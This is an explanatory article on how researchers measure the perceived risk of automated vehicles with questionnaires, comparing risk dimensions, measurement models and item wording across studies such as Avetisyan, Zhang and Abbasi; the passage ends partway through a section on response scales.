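# Measuring the Perceived Risk of Automated Vehicles with Rating Scales

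## What perceived risk means and how it differs from trust, safety and acceptance

Perceived risk is a person's judgement or feeling of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Researchers who study automated vehicles (vehicles that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part or all of a trip) mostly measure it by showing people a drive, or taking them on one, and asking them to rate the risk on a numbered scale. Manufacturers and regulators have reason to care about these ratings because people may refuse to ride in a vehicle they think is dangerous, or stop watching a system that still needs watching if they think it is harmless.

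Suppose a passenger crosses a city in a driverless taxi. The car waits a long time at an empty junction, brakes hard for a plastic bag and takes a route she does not know, but it arrives without hitting anything or breaking a traffic rule. A researcher then asks how strongly she agrees, from 1 to 7, that the ride was risky, and she answers 6. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes how physically safe driving like this can look dangerous when it is unusual and passengers cannot tell what the vehicle is about to do.

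The safe arrival does not prove her wrong. Actual risk combines the probability of an accident with its severity; He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, call it operational risk. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

risk = probability × severity

A one-in-a-thousand chance of €1,000 of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of €1 million of damage both amount to an expected €1 of damage per trip, though few people would feel the same about them. You can't tell from a single ride how likely damage is or how large it would be. If one ride in a hundred ended in a crash, the passengers on the other 99 would still get home unhurt, and a risk rating of 6 would be sensible for any of them. A passenger's rating should therefore be compared with the record of many similar rides.

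Some risk researchers dislike the term "actual risk". A National Academies text on risk communication has a section headed "The Distinction Between 'Actual' and 'Perceived' Risks Is Misconceived". Estimates of crash risk also depend on judgement, such as which harms to count or whether mileage on dry summer roads can be used to estimate risk in winter. Vehicle researchers still use the distinction as a practical way to separate estimates based on accident data from answers on a questionnaire.

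### Perceived safety, trust and acceptance

Perceived safety is the feeling of being safe in or near the vehicle. Many researchers treat it as the opposite of perceived risk, and He and colleagues use the two terms more or less interchangeably. Others define it more broadly. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) lists several definitions, including a belief about how the vehicle will affect one's well-being and a climate in which people feel relaxed and comfortable. Under the broader definitions, a passenger can perceive little risk without feeling safe, because they may think a crash very unlikely and still feel tense in every bend.

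Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed drivers whose cars steer and keep their distance under the driver's supervision. About 87% agreed that they felt safe most of the time, and 21% agreed that they were concerned about their general safety most of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some drivers must have agreed with both statements. Careless reading may explain part of this overlap, but treating one answer as the exact reverse of the other is an assumption.

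Trust is harder to define. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, cite a review of 171 papers that counted 129 definitions. Research on automation relies on two of them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

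Trust is an attitude in the first definition and closer to an intention in the second. Lee and See argue for keeping the steps separate: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that the car brakes well, so she trusts it and intends to switch the automation on, though she may not end up doing so. Mayer et al. wrote about people in organisations and limited their definition to trust in a party that seems to act with volition, which fits a car awkwardly. He et al. nonetheless consider the definition applicable to driving automation.

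A driver can trust her car completely and still judge a mountain road in freezing fog to be risky. Risk can also exist without trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who plants a crop and takes a risk on the rain, but does not trust the weather because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Trust also requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues point out that a manager who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, if a car always brakes too late, its passenger can predict what it will do but has no reason to trust it.

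People can also trust a system more than its capabilities warrant, which Lee and See call overtrust. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If the crew had filled out a questionnaire while the ship was drifting, they would presumably have reported low perceived risk.

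Acceptance is willingness to use the vehicle. Researchers usually measure it as a stated intention and rarely as actual use. Either acceptance or trust can be present without the other. Lee and See note that operators who trust a system and intend to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Mayer and colleagues observe that people also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, so a passenger who has missed the last train may well get into a robotaxi she distrusts. People can also reject a vehicle for reasons unrelated to crashes. A taxi driver, for example, might think it perfectly safe and still oppose it. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars*, surveyed 2,000 people and examined whether acceptance changes when respondents imagine themselves as taxi drivers.

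### Who is driving

The risks an automated vehicle poses to a person depend on how much of the driving that person still does. The usual measure of this is a six-level classification from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No continuous steering or speed control | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
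| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and the system all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives whole trips within set limits, such as one city | Rides, with no duty to take over inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human driver could | Rides |

Descriptions of Level 3 automation vary. Naiseh and colleagues write that the driver must stay alert, as at Levels 1 and 2. The description by He and colleagues is closer to the standard. They write that from Level 3 upwards drivers can gradually turn their attention away but must be ready to step in if the automation fails.

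A Level 2 driver must monitor the automation and intervene when needed, so her risk includes her own lapses. Nordhoff and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to monitor a reliable system for long, even when explicitly told to do so. A robotaxi passenger does not have to monitor the vehicle and can do little if it errs, and this lack of control may itself make a ride seem riskier. A statement such as "I could prevent an accident if something went wrong" makes sense for the driver but is almost meaningless for the passenger, so the same score from each would mean different things. Naiseh and colleagues make a similar point about trust, noting that what holds at one level of automation may not apply at others.

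### From a feeling to a number

Perceived risk is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that can't be observed directly and is inferred from what people say or do. To measure it, they write items, which are single questions or statements that respondents rate. Most items use a Likert response format, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, in which respondents choose among ordered steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Nordhoff and colleagues used five steps, but seven are also common.

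Answers to a single item depend heavily on its wording, so researchers often combine several items into a composite score, the average or sum of the answers. They must first score all the items in the same direction. Suppose high scores should mean high risk, and a respondent using a seven-point scale gives 3 to "an accident seemed likely" and 6 to "I felt safe". A high score on the second item means low risk, so the researcher subtracts the 6 from 8 to get 2, and the composite is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5.

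Averaging items makes sense only if they concern the same thing. A dimension is one distinct kind of perceived risk, and it needs its own items to have its own score. For example, one passenger may think a car is likely to break down but unlikely to hurt anyone, and rate the two risks 7 and 1. Another may be mildly worried about both and rate each 4. Both passengers average 4, so the composite score doesn't show how their perceptions differ.

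*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) divides perceived risk into reliability, accident risk, performance uncertainty and safety. Seventy people watched recorded drives by real automated vehicles, one with errors and one without, and after each drive rated it on these four parts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other researchers divide perceived risk quite differently, partly because the idea came from two literatures.

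### Consumer research and the psychology of hazards

The older of the two traditions is consumer research. In 1960 Raymond Bauer proposed treating buying as a form of risk-taking, since a shopper cannot know beforehand how a purchase will turn out. Park and colleagues summarise perceived risk in this sense as the consumer's awareness of their own uncertainty about the result of choosing a product. It need not involve injury. In 1972 Jacob Jacoby and Leon Kaplan separated financial, performance, physical, psychological and social risk: a product may waste the buyer's money, fail to work, cause bodily harm, clash with the buyer's self-image or look foolish to other people. Vehicle researchers took from this tradition the habit of splitting risk into parts, and "performance uncertainty" in the four-part rating resembles Bauer's idea.

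The other literature began with a public dispute over technology. Experts in the 1970s could show that some feared technologies killed few people, but the public still feared them. In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues (1978) asked lay people to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and qualities such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst extreme on every undesirable quality. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less risky. Nuclear power still often feels less safe than driving, though driving kills far more people. In 1987 Slovic grouped many of these qualities into two broad factors, dread and the unknown.

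Automated vehicles are hard to place on this map. Cars are familiar, but automated ones take away the control that makes driving feel tolerable, and most people have never ridden in one. Naiseh and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which unfamiliarity and dread both shaped how consumers saw the risks. Park and colleagues build on the same tradition by treating perceived risk as one influence on acceptance, alongside perceived benefit, trust, knowledge and image. Their approach allows a person to see considerable risk in an automated vehicle and still want one.

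### How researchers order risk and trust

People who see more risk in an automated vehicle tend to report less trust in it. Several studies have found this correlation, including a driving simulator study by He and colleagues. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

Avetisyan and colleagues treat risk as something that lowers trust, since a person who sees a high chance of failure may come to mistrust even a system that has proved reliable. Nordhoff and colleagues likewise modelled perceived safety as an influence on trust. On this account, a passenger whose car brakes hard feels in danger and trusts the car less as a result. Other researchers listed by He and colleagues, including Choi and Ji (2015) and Xu and colleagues (2018), reverse the order and treat trust as an influence on perceived risk. In their view, a passenger who already trusts the car takes the same hard braking as a sign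 that its sensors detected something she missed.

Perceived safety may lead to trust, or trust may lead to perceived safety, and a questionnaire that people fill in only once cannot show which. Nordhoff and colleagues estimated a strong path from perceived safety to trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.69, but the underlying correlation would be just as strong if trust came first. Some researchers allow for influence in both directions. An experimenter can try to change one and measure the effect on the other, but almost anything that makes a car seem less dangerous, such as a good accident record, is also a reason to trust it.

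Mayer and colleagues give risk a different role: "The need for trust only arises in a risky situation". In their model, a person takes the chance if their trust exceeds the perceived risk and declines if it falls short. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020) applies the idea to cars: the higher the perceived risk of a situation, the more trust a person needs before relying on the vehicle. On this view, risk and trust need not be correlated. A commuter who uses the automation on a dry motorway and switches it off in snow, for example, may trust it equally on both days.

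The disagreement is partly about what "risk" covers. Mayer and colleagues deliberately exclude from perceived risk anything that concerns the party to be trusted, which leaves situational risks such as snow and traffic. Many vehicle questionnaires instead measure relational risk, the risk of relying on a particular automated system, so the answers already reflect some trust or distrust. Two of the four parts of Avetisyan and colleagues' risk rating, reliability and performance uncertainty, are plainly about the vehicle, and one of the six items on the trust scale they gave the same people is about risk. Some of the correlation between two such measures therefore comes from the wording of their items, whether perceived risk affects trust or trust affects perceived risk.

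## Choosing which kinds of risk to measure

Before writing any items, a researcher has to decide which risks to ask about. A passenger in a driverless taxi might worry about a crash, about missing her train, or about who will see the record of where she went. Later analysis can't recover a worry that the questionnaire left out. If the questionnaire combines these worries, researchers won't know which one changed the score.

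### One overall question

The quickest option is to ask for a single rating of overall risk. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), people watched videos of an automated vehicle and rated the risk of harm in the specific driving situation from 0 to 10. One question takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every video or at every junction. They can use the ratings to rank situations from least to most dangerous, but not to explain why a situation ranked where it did.

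Even a question about overall risk has to specify what participants are rating. *What Did My Car Say?* asked about one situation, while *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* asked how risky automated vehicles are in general. In a brain-imaging study, *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much risk or threat they had felt from the whole scenario, and separately from the traffic accident at its end. A driver who had been relaxed until the accident could reasonably answer 2 for the scenario and 7 for the accident.

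*Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) measures trust with a composite of ten questions and argues against single-item outcomes on the grounds that people are bad at putting complex, implicit judgements into words. The same objection applies to a question such as "how risky are automated vehicles?", which asks respondents to judge a whole technology. It applies less when they have just watched one car pull out in front of a lorry. The more practical weakness of a single item is that the respondent may slip or misread the question, and there is no other answer to check against.

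### The road or the car

A high overall rating might reflect concern about the car or only about the weather. *No Risk No Trust* (Li et al., 2019) separates the two by measuring situational risk, which comes from the driving situation, and relational risk, which comes from relying on the automation. An item for situational risk might read "this is a dangerous stretch of road", and one for relational risk "it is risky to let this car drive here". Li and colleagues designed nine driving scenarios to find out which features of a drive affect the two ratings.

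It is useful to measure relational and situational risk separately because a manufacturer can reduce relational risk but can't control situational hazards such as ice. There is also a theoretical reason to separate them. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker reviewed the limited research on risk and trust in automation and concluded that relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust, whereas situational risk affects behavioural trust, meaning whether people rely on the system. Averaging the two would make it hard to see either pattern.

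Situational and relational risk are harder for respondents to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the risk of relying on a car in a particular situation depends partly on the situation itself. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* did not adopt an existing scale of the two, partly because it still needed validation. However, researchers can start from the scales of both that Stuck developed and validated for a doctoral thesis completed in 2020.

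### Crashes, data, money and time

Researchers can also divide risk by what a person stands to lose. *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public's acceptance of automated vehicles* (Zhang et al., 2019) measured two kinds of risk in a survey of 216 people about Level 3 vehicles. Safety risk concerns harm from the vehicle's driving, and an item might read "I worry that a malfunction could cause an accident". Privacy risk concerns the traveller's data, for example whether an insurer or a hacker could get her routes.

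Measuring safety risk and privacy risk separately suits a researcher who wants to know whether worries about data matter after accounting for worries about crashes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that lowering perceived safety risk could help build initial trust but did not say the same of privacy risk, a difference that a single item on overall risk would have hidden.

In *An investigation of perceived risk dimensions in acceptability of shared autonomous vehicles* (2024), Abbasi, Mamdoohi and colleagues adapted six facets of perceived risk from consumer research. They surveyed 723 adults in Tehran about a service in which strangers would share a driverless car. The survey used fifteen items, two or three for each facet, with answers from 1 to 5.

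| Facet | What the respondent fears | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The vehicle will not do its job properly | Nobody can guarantee that it will perform safely |
| Financial | It will cost more than expected | It will cost more than ordinary car-sharing |
| Physical | Someone will suffer bodily or mental harm | Strangers in the vehicle might hurt me |
| Security | Others will take or misuse personal data | It will collect too much information about me |
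| Social | Using it will lower one's standing with others | My family doesn't want me to use it |
| Time | It will waste time or effort | It will be slow and make me late |

These facets help explain why people might stay away from a service, since many reasons for not taking a shared taxi have nothing to do with crashes, but they are much less useful for studying fear of crashes. Abbasi and colleagues define physical risk broadly enough to include collisions, but both of their physical items are about the other passengers. Someone who fears a collision can express it only through the performance items. A low physical score in this survey therefore means that people are relaxed about strangers, though they may still expect the car to crash.

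The social items have a similar problem. Social risk is defined as losing status, but neither item mentions status, and one is about whether people who dislike the service are right. Respondents who agree with that item are close to saying that they don't want to use the service. This is a reason for caution about the finding that social risk had the strongest association with intention to use it.

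### Dread and the unknown

Fischhoff and Slovic's approach measures what sort of hazard people see something as, rather than listing possible losses. Khan (2022), in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the two main dimensions. Dread risk is high when people cannot control a hazard or easily reduce it, do not choose to face it, and expect it to kill. Unknown risk, which Khan also calls unfamiliarity, is high when people cannot observe the hazard, do not understand it, expect its effects to be delayed, or regard it as new. In a typical item, respondents rate a technology on a seven-point scale from a risk that people have learned to live with calmly to one that they dread.

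Chikaraishi, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perception and social acceptability of autonomous vehicles*, applied the method in Hiroshima. In March 2017, 1,442 people watched a short animation about automated vehicles that also raised one or more possible problems: a system error, a hacker taking control, or an event the car could not cope with. They then rated automated cars and buses, along with other technologies and activities, on nine characteristics:

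- whether people face the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm occurs
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well experts understand it
- whether people can control it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people dread it
- how severe the consequences are

Automated vehicles were rated neutral on dread and high on unfamiliarity compared with the other technologies. Chikaraishi and colleagues inferred that public opinion would probably shift as people learned more. Khan reports a second survey of 1,035 people in Hiroshima in March 2020, after two well-publicised public demonstrations of automated vehicles. Both dread and unfamiliarity had fallen. The demonstrations may have caused this, but so may three years of other news about automated vehicles, and there was no comparison city without demonstrations to help separate the two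 effects.

In *Risk Perceptions and Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Khan, Fujiwara and colleagues (2022) compared the 2017 Japanese answers with those of 781 people in Israel in 2021. They dropped newness and the timing of harm, which left seven characteristics, though Khan's dissertation summary gives the number as six. Respondents also scored the overall risk of each technology. They gave the least risky one a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 12 meant 20% riskier than the least risky. In both countries, people rated automated vehicles as less risky than ordinary motor vehicles but riskier than railways and bicycles. Respondents saw Level 4 vehicles as slightly riskier and slightly more beneficial than Level 3 vehicles.

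The Israeli respondents were more willing to accept the risks of automated vehicles. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to culture, but the surveys were four years apart, so the effects of country and year are hard to separate. In both samples, dread was more strongly associated with low acceptability than unfamiliarity was. Automated vehicles score high on unfamiliarity, which information can reduce, but this may improve acceptance less than the first Hiroshima survey suggested, because dread seems to matter more. Khan also points out that explaining hacking and system errors might make the vehicles both more familiar and more dreaded.

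The dimensions were not quite the same in Japan and Israel. Khan and colleagues used factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose scores rise and fall together. In Japan, the item on whether people dread the risk fell into the dread group, but in Israel it fell into the unfamiliarity group, along with the two items about knowledge. The Israeli "unfamiliarity" score therefore includes a question about dread, unlike the Japanese one, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

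This method is also slow. The Japanese questionnaire covered 20 activities and technologies, so the nine characteristics alone required 180 ratings. Researchers can use it to compare how people see automated vehicles with how they see nuclear power or handguns, but it is too long to fill in after every ride.

### One feeling or a sum of separate risks

Researchers often combine several items or dimensions into one score. Whether this is appropriate depends on how they think the items relate to perceived risk. There are two main models of this relationship.

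In a reflective model, the answers are symptoms of one underlying feeling. Suppose a taxi brakes hard and its passenger then rates three statements: "the ride felt dangerous", "I was on edge" and "I wanted to get out". Her alarm raises all three answers. In symbols,

answer to item *i* = loading *i* × feeling + error *i*

where the loading is how strongly the feeling affects that answer. If the scores are standardised and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.56. The items are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one makes the measure less precise without changing what it is about.

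In a formative model, the items are ingredients of a total. The same passenger might face some risk of a crash, some risk that the operator leaks her data and some risk of arriving late:

total risk = weight 1 × crash risk + weight 2 × data risk + weight 3 × delay risk + anything left out

If the operator starts deleting its trip records, the data risk and the total risk score both fall, but the passenger has no reason to become less afraid of a crash. Items that measure different kinds of risk need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the total means. The researcher also has to choose how to weight the items. Equal weights treat a late arrival as seriously as a crash. Weights chosen to predict an outcome, such as intention to ride, will change when the outcome changes, and so will the total.

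Abbasi and colleagues used a reflective model within each facet, so the three items on data, for example, are supposed to express one worry about security. That model looks much less plausible across facets. Security risk and time risk correlated at only 0.14, so a person's fear of data theft barely predicts whether she expects to be late. Performance and social risk correlated at 0.69, the highest of the fifteen pairs. Abbasi and colleagues sensibly kept the six facets separate, since anyone who added them together would be building a formative total and would need to defend the weights.

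Other studies have added up distinct concerns without specifying a measurement model. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* measured perceived risk with eight items, one of them about automated vehicles sharing the road with human drivers, and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74. Alpha indicates how consistently a set of items varies together, which matters if all eight reflect one general worry. If they are separate risks that add up, a low alpha would not be a problem, and alpha could not show whether the list was complete.

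Correlations alone can't settle the choice of model. Separate risks may be correlated because they share a cause. For example, a badly maintained car is more likely both to break down and to crash. It helps to ask what would happen if one risk changed and the others stayed the same, and then, if possible, to run that experiment.

### Is the four-part rating four dimensions?

Avetisyan and colleagues used a four-part rating that covers whether the vehicle works consistently (reliability), whether it will crash (accident risk), whether one can tell how well it will perform (performance uncertainty) and whether it is safe. A passenger could in principle rate the first three differently. The fourth is harder to separate, because a passenger presumably judges safety by considering the other three, above all the chance of an accident.

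The rating therefore mixes different kinds of judgement. Reliability and performance uncertainty describe the vehicle, accident risk describes an outcome, and safety is close to an overall verdict. A formative total would count accident risk twice, because the safety verdict already includes it. Each judgement may also lead to the next. A passenger who notices that the car is unreliable may become unsure what it will do next, start to expect an accident, and conclude that the car is unsafe. An average of the four would then mix causes with their effects.

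Avetisyan and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the four dimensions of their rating, but Zhang and colleagues' model has only two types of perceived risk, safety and privacy, and the four-part rating leaves out privacy. The four parts may divide what Zhang and colleagues treated as a single safety risk, in which case one would expect them to behave like a single scale.

Avetisyan and colleagues report only one mean risk score for each condition, so the published results do not show whether its four parts changed together. In the group that had received no information about risk beforehand, the mean rose from 3.86 after the drive without errors to 5.40 after the drive with errors, an increase of about 1.5 points. If the score is a simple average, all four parts may have risen by 1.5, or reliability and performance uncertainty may have worsened by 3 points each while accident risk and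 safety did not change. The second pattern is quite possible. People watched the car fail to get through a construction zone, receive wrong guidance from its remote support team and not clearly explain why it had disengaged, and they could have judged it unreliable without expecting anyone to get hurt.

Avetisyan and colleagues used factor analysis to sort the 19 emotion words that participants also rated into four groups (hostility, confidence, anxiety and loneliness), but they did not do the same for the risk items. Factor analysis of those items, or even a table of correlations between the four parts of risk, would be a good start. If the parts correlated about as strongly as repeated answers to the same question, there would be little reason to call them dimensions.

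A better test would use drives designed to be poor on one part of the rating but not another. In one, the car stops in front of some traffic cones and stays there, which is unreliable but harmless. In another, it drives smoothly and predictably but passes every cyclist far too closely. If people rate the first drive worse on reliability and the second worse on accident risk, they are making at least two judgements. If they rate both drives badly on everything, the four prompts measure a single judgement. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to treat the rating as one judgement.

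Some researchers would classify much of this content as trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), the trust survey after each drive covered the vehicle's reliability over time, its predictability and how safely it drives. The trust questionnaire in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* includes danger to oneself and danger to others, scored in reverse. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a widely available trust scale with a subscale for reliability and competence. Together, these trust measures touch on all four parts of the risk rating. In *The Risk-Based View of Trust*, a paper about business partnerships, Das and Teng (2004) call trust and perceived risk "mirror images of each other". But a researcher who wants to know whether risk affects trust needs measures of the two that don't overlap. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance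 of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports on a study that treated trust in the vehicle's reliability and performance as an influence on perceived risk, which would make no sense if the risk score already included reliability.

A study of crashes alone can divide perceived risk more neatly, by measuring different responses to the same danger. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) describes earlier driving research that measured the feeling of safety, worry, the estimated probability of a crash, and concern about being injured or injuring others in one. With separate measures, a researcher can check whether people who think a crash is unlikely still worry about it.

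### Same name, different risk

Labels are a poor guide to what a questionnaire measured. In their review of earlier studies, Abbasi and colleagues list Zhang and colleagues' safety risk as performance risk, and Zhang and colleagues' privacy risk as security risk. Classing safety risk as performance risk is defensible, because Abbasi and colleagues' definition of performance risk mentions accidents and malfunctions. However, their performance items also include poor choice of route. Anyone who pools studies because they share the label "performance risk" will therefore average concerns about inconvenient routes with fear of fatal accidents.

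The list of facets of consumer risk has changed too. Jacoby and Kaplan's original five included psychological risk, but Abbasi and colleagues credit them with a list that has security risk instead. The meaning of "relational risk" also varies. Das and Teng use it for cooperation between firms, and Li and colleagues use it for reliance on a car.

Researchers mix up safety and trust in the same way. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust* notes that some have measured a construct called "trust in safety", while others have measured perceived safety with items about trust. It warns that both researchers and respondents may be unable to tell the two apart. Sirgabsou and colleagues list perceived risk as a component of trust. Park and colleagues take their "risk perception paradigm" from Slovic but do not give separate scores for dread and unknown risk.

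It is therefore worth reading the items before comparing two studies, and if a paper doesn't print them, treating its dimension names with some suspicion. When planning a new study, it is easier to start from the research question and work back to the kinds of risk:

| What the researcher wants to know | What to measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several drives or situations seems most dangerous? | One overall item | Gives no reason for the answer |
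| Are people worried about the road or about the car? | Situational and relational risk | Judgements of the car depend partly on the road |
| Do worries about data matter as well as worries about crashes? | Safety risk and privacy risk | Leaves out cost, delay and social pressure |
| Why might people avoid a new transport service? | The six consumer facets | Fear of crashes may sit under "performance" |
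| How do automated vehicles compare with other hazards in people's minds? | Dread and unknown risk | Takes many ratings, and items may group differently in another country |
| Did an error make a drive seem worse overall? | The four-part rating, read as one score | Doesn't show which part changed |
| Can a car seem unreliable without seeming dangerous? | Reliability and accident risk, each with several items and its own score | Keep reliability out of the trust scale |

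## Writing and scoring the four-part rating

A researcher who wants to reuse the four-part rating has to write most of it herself. In their preprint, Avetisyan and colleagues name the parts (reliability, accident risk, performance uncertainty and safety) and the seven-point agreement scale, but they do not list the statements that people rated or say how many there were. They report a reliability figure for each of the four groups of emotion words but none for the risk rating. The only clue to the wording is their citation of Zhang and colleagues.

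### Where the four parts came from

The model in Zhang and colleagues' *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public’s acceptance* includes only safety risk and privacy risk, so any link to the four parts has to be in the individual items. Two later papers list items that they trace to the 2019 study, but the lists differ.

*The Impact of Privacy Risk Perception on Initial Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists two safety items, one about the technology's overall safety and one about malfunctions causing accidents. Its three privacy items are about companies collecting too much personal information, using it for other purposes or sharing it without permission. According to the paper, Zhang and colleagues borrowed these items too, taking the safety items from Zmud and colleagues (2016) and the privacy items from Kyriakidis and colleagues (2015).

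*The central role of trust and perceived risk* (Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues, 2025) lists four risk items "based on" the same paper. One is nearly identical to Sun and colleagues' item about malfunctions, so Zhang and colleagues very probably used some version of it. The other three aren't in Sun and colleagues' list. Zhang and colleagues' exact wording is harder to recover because Sun and colleagues worked in Chinese and Kenesei and colleagues surveyed Hungarians.

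| Part of the 2025 rating | Closest item in Sun and colleagues | Closest item in Kenesei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | None among the risk items | Something will probably go wrong |
| Accident risk | Malfunctions may cause accidents | Malfunctions may cause accidents |
| Performance uncertainty | None | The vehicles may not perform well |
| Safety | Worry about the technology's overall safety | None |

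Accident risk and safety therefore probably go back to Zhang and colleagues. Performance uncertainty has at best a loose precedent. Reliability differs from the other three because Sun and colleagues, who ask whether automated vehicles are reliable, count the answer as trust and trace the item to Choi and Ji.

Leaving out privacy makes sense because a video of a drive doesn't show what a company does with its passengers' data. But Avetisyan and colleagues also changed what people were judging. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) describes the 2019 study as face-to-face interviews in which drivers gave their views on a type of vehicle. The 2025 participants rated a particular drive they had just watched. Because so much changed, we can learn little about the 2025 rating from any evidence that the 2019 items worked well.

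Loose attribution is common in this field. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) credits five sources for a whole table of questions in a single note, so readers can't tell the source of each question. The questionnaire in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) is clearer because it puts a reference beside each borrowed statement.

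### Describing the vehicle and the trip

Respondents need to know what kind of vehicle they are judging. The facial-emotion questionnaire opens by defining an automated vehicle as one at SAE Level 4 or above, which can drive without human supervision. Sun and colleagues told participants that a Level 3 car could keep and change lanes but still needed human help in complex situations. A plain description like this is more useful than the level number, which few respondents will recognise. Kenesei and colleagues asked about Level 5, so their respondents were judging a very different vehicle from the one in Sun and colleagues' study, even when they answered the same item about malfunctions.

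The items also have to refer only to the trip being rated. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a study of how explanations affect passengers, had participants answer based on the drive they had just finished, but one item stated that using the vehicle "would be dangerous". A participant who had a calm drive could agree because she was thinking about future trips in heavy rain. Wording the item in the past tense would have limited her answer to the drive she had just taken.

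Who might get hurt also matters. A car that passes cyclists too closely may be quite safe for its passenger. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* has separate statements about the risk to people inside the vehicle and the risk to other road users. Avetisyan and colleagues' participants watched the drives on a monitor and were in no danger, so a new version of the rating should tell participants whose place to imagine themselves in.

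A new version might begin: "You have just watched a car drive itself across a city. Imagine that you were its passenger." It could then ask for agreement with four statements. These are illustrations and not the wording used in 2025:

- Reliability: "The car drove reliably."
- Accident risk: "An accident seemed likely."
- Performance uncertainty: "I was unsure how well the car would handle the next situation."
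- Safety: "The drive was safe for me."

### Faults in the wording

A double-barrelled item asks about two things but allows one answer. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* includes the statement "I am concerned about equipment and system failures in AVs". The double wording does little harm here, since few passengers could say whether a fault lay in the equipment or the system. The same questionnaire has a more serious problem in a seven-point scale that runs from all risk and no benefit to no risk and all benefit. Someone who sees a great deal of both has to choose the middle, which is also the answer for people who see little of either.

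An easy mistake in writing the four-part rating is to merge two of the parts in one item, such as "the car was reliable and safe". A passenger who found the car safe but unreliable couldn't answer it.

If an item asks how risky a ride was without offering a comparison, passengers may choose different ones. One may compare the ride with a train journey and answer 5, while another compares it with her brother's motorbike and answers 2, though they feel the same about the car. Researchers can specify the comparison by asking whether the ride seemed more or less risky than the same trip with a careful human driver, but the answer then also depends on what people think of human drivers. This comparison is useful in a study of whether people would switch to automated taxis, but it only adds noise to a study of whether one drive seemed worse than another.

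Qualifiers can make an answer ambiguous. *A Transparency Paradox?* includes the statement that the vehicle would be "somewhat frightening". A terrified participant might strongly agree, or she might disagree because "somewhat" is far too weak. The word "may" in Kenesei and colleagues' item doesn't specify how likely an accident is. Almost any machine may malfunction and cause one, so people can agree with the item while thinking the chance is tiny.

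Researchers often mix favourable and unfavourable statements, as in the illustrative items above, to spot respondents who tick the same column all the way down. But some people misread a statement when the direction changes, especially if it contains a negative. For example, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* includes "I have no concerns walking as usual", so a worried pedestrian has to disagree with having no concerns.

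Reversing the score does not always fix the mismatch. Nordhoff and colleagues reversed the scores of two negative items on their perceived safety scale. The item about feeling anxious fitted well with the others, but the item about being concerned for one's general safety did not, and they dropped it. Since one of the two items fitted, the change of direction probably does not fully explain why the other did not.

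### Choosing the answers people can give

Avetisyan and colleagues give labels for the two ends of their scale, 1 ("strongly disagree") and 7 ("strongly agree"). *A Transparency Paradox?* gives a label for every step: strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, neither agree nor disagree, somewhat agree, agree, strongly agree. With full labels, respondents don't have to guess what a 3 means, and other researchers can reproduce the scale.

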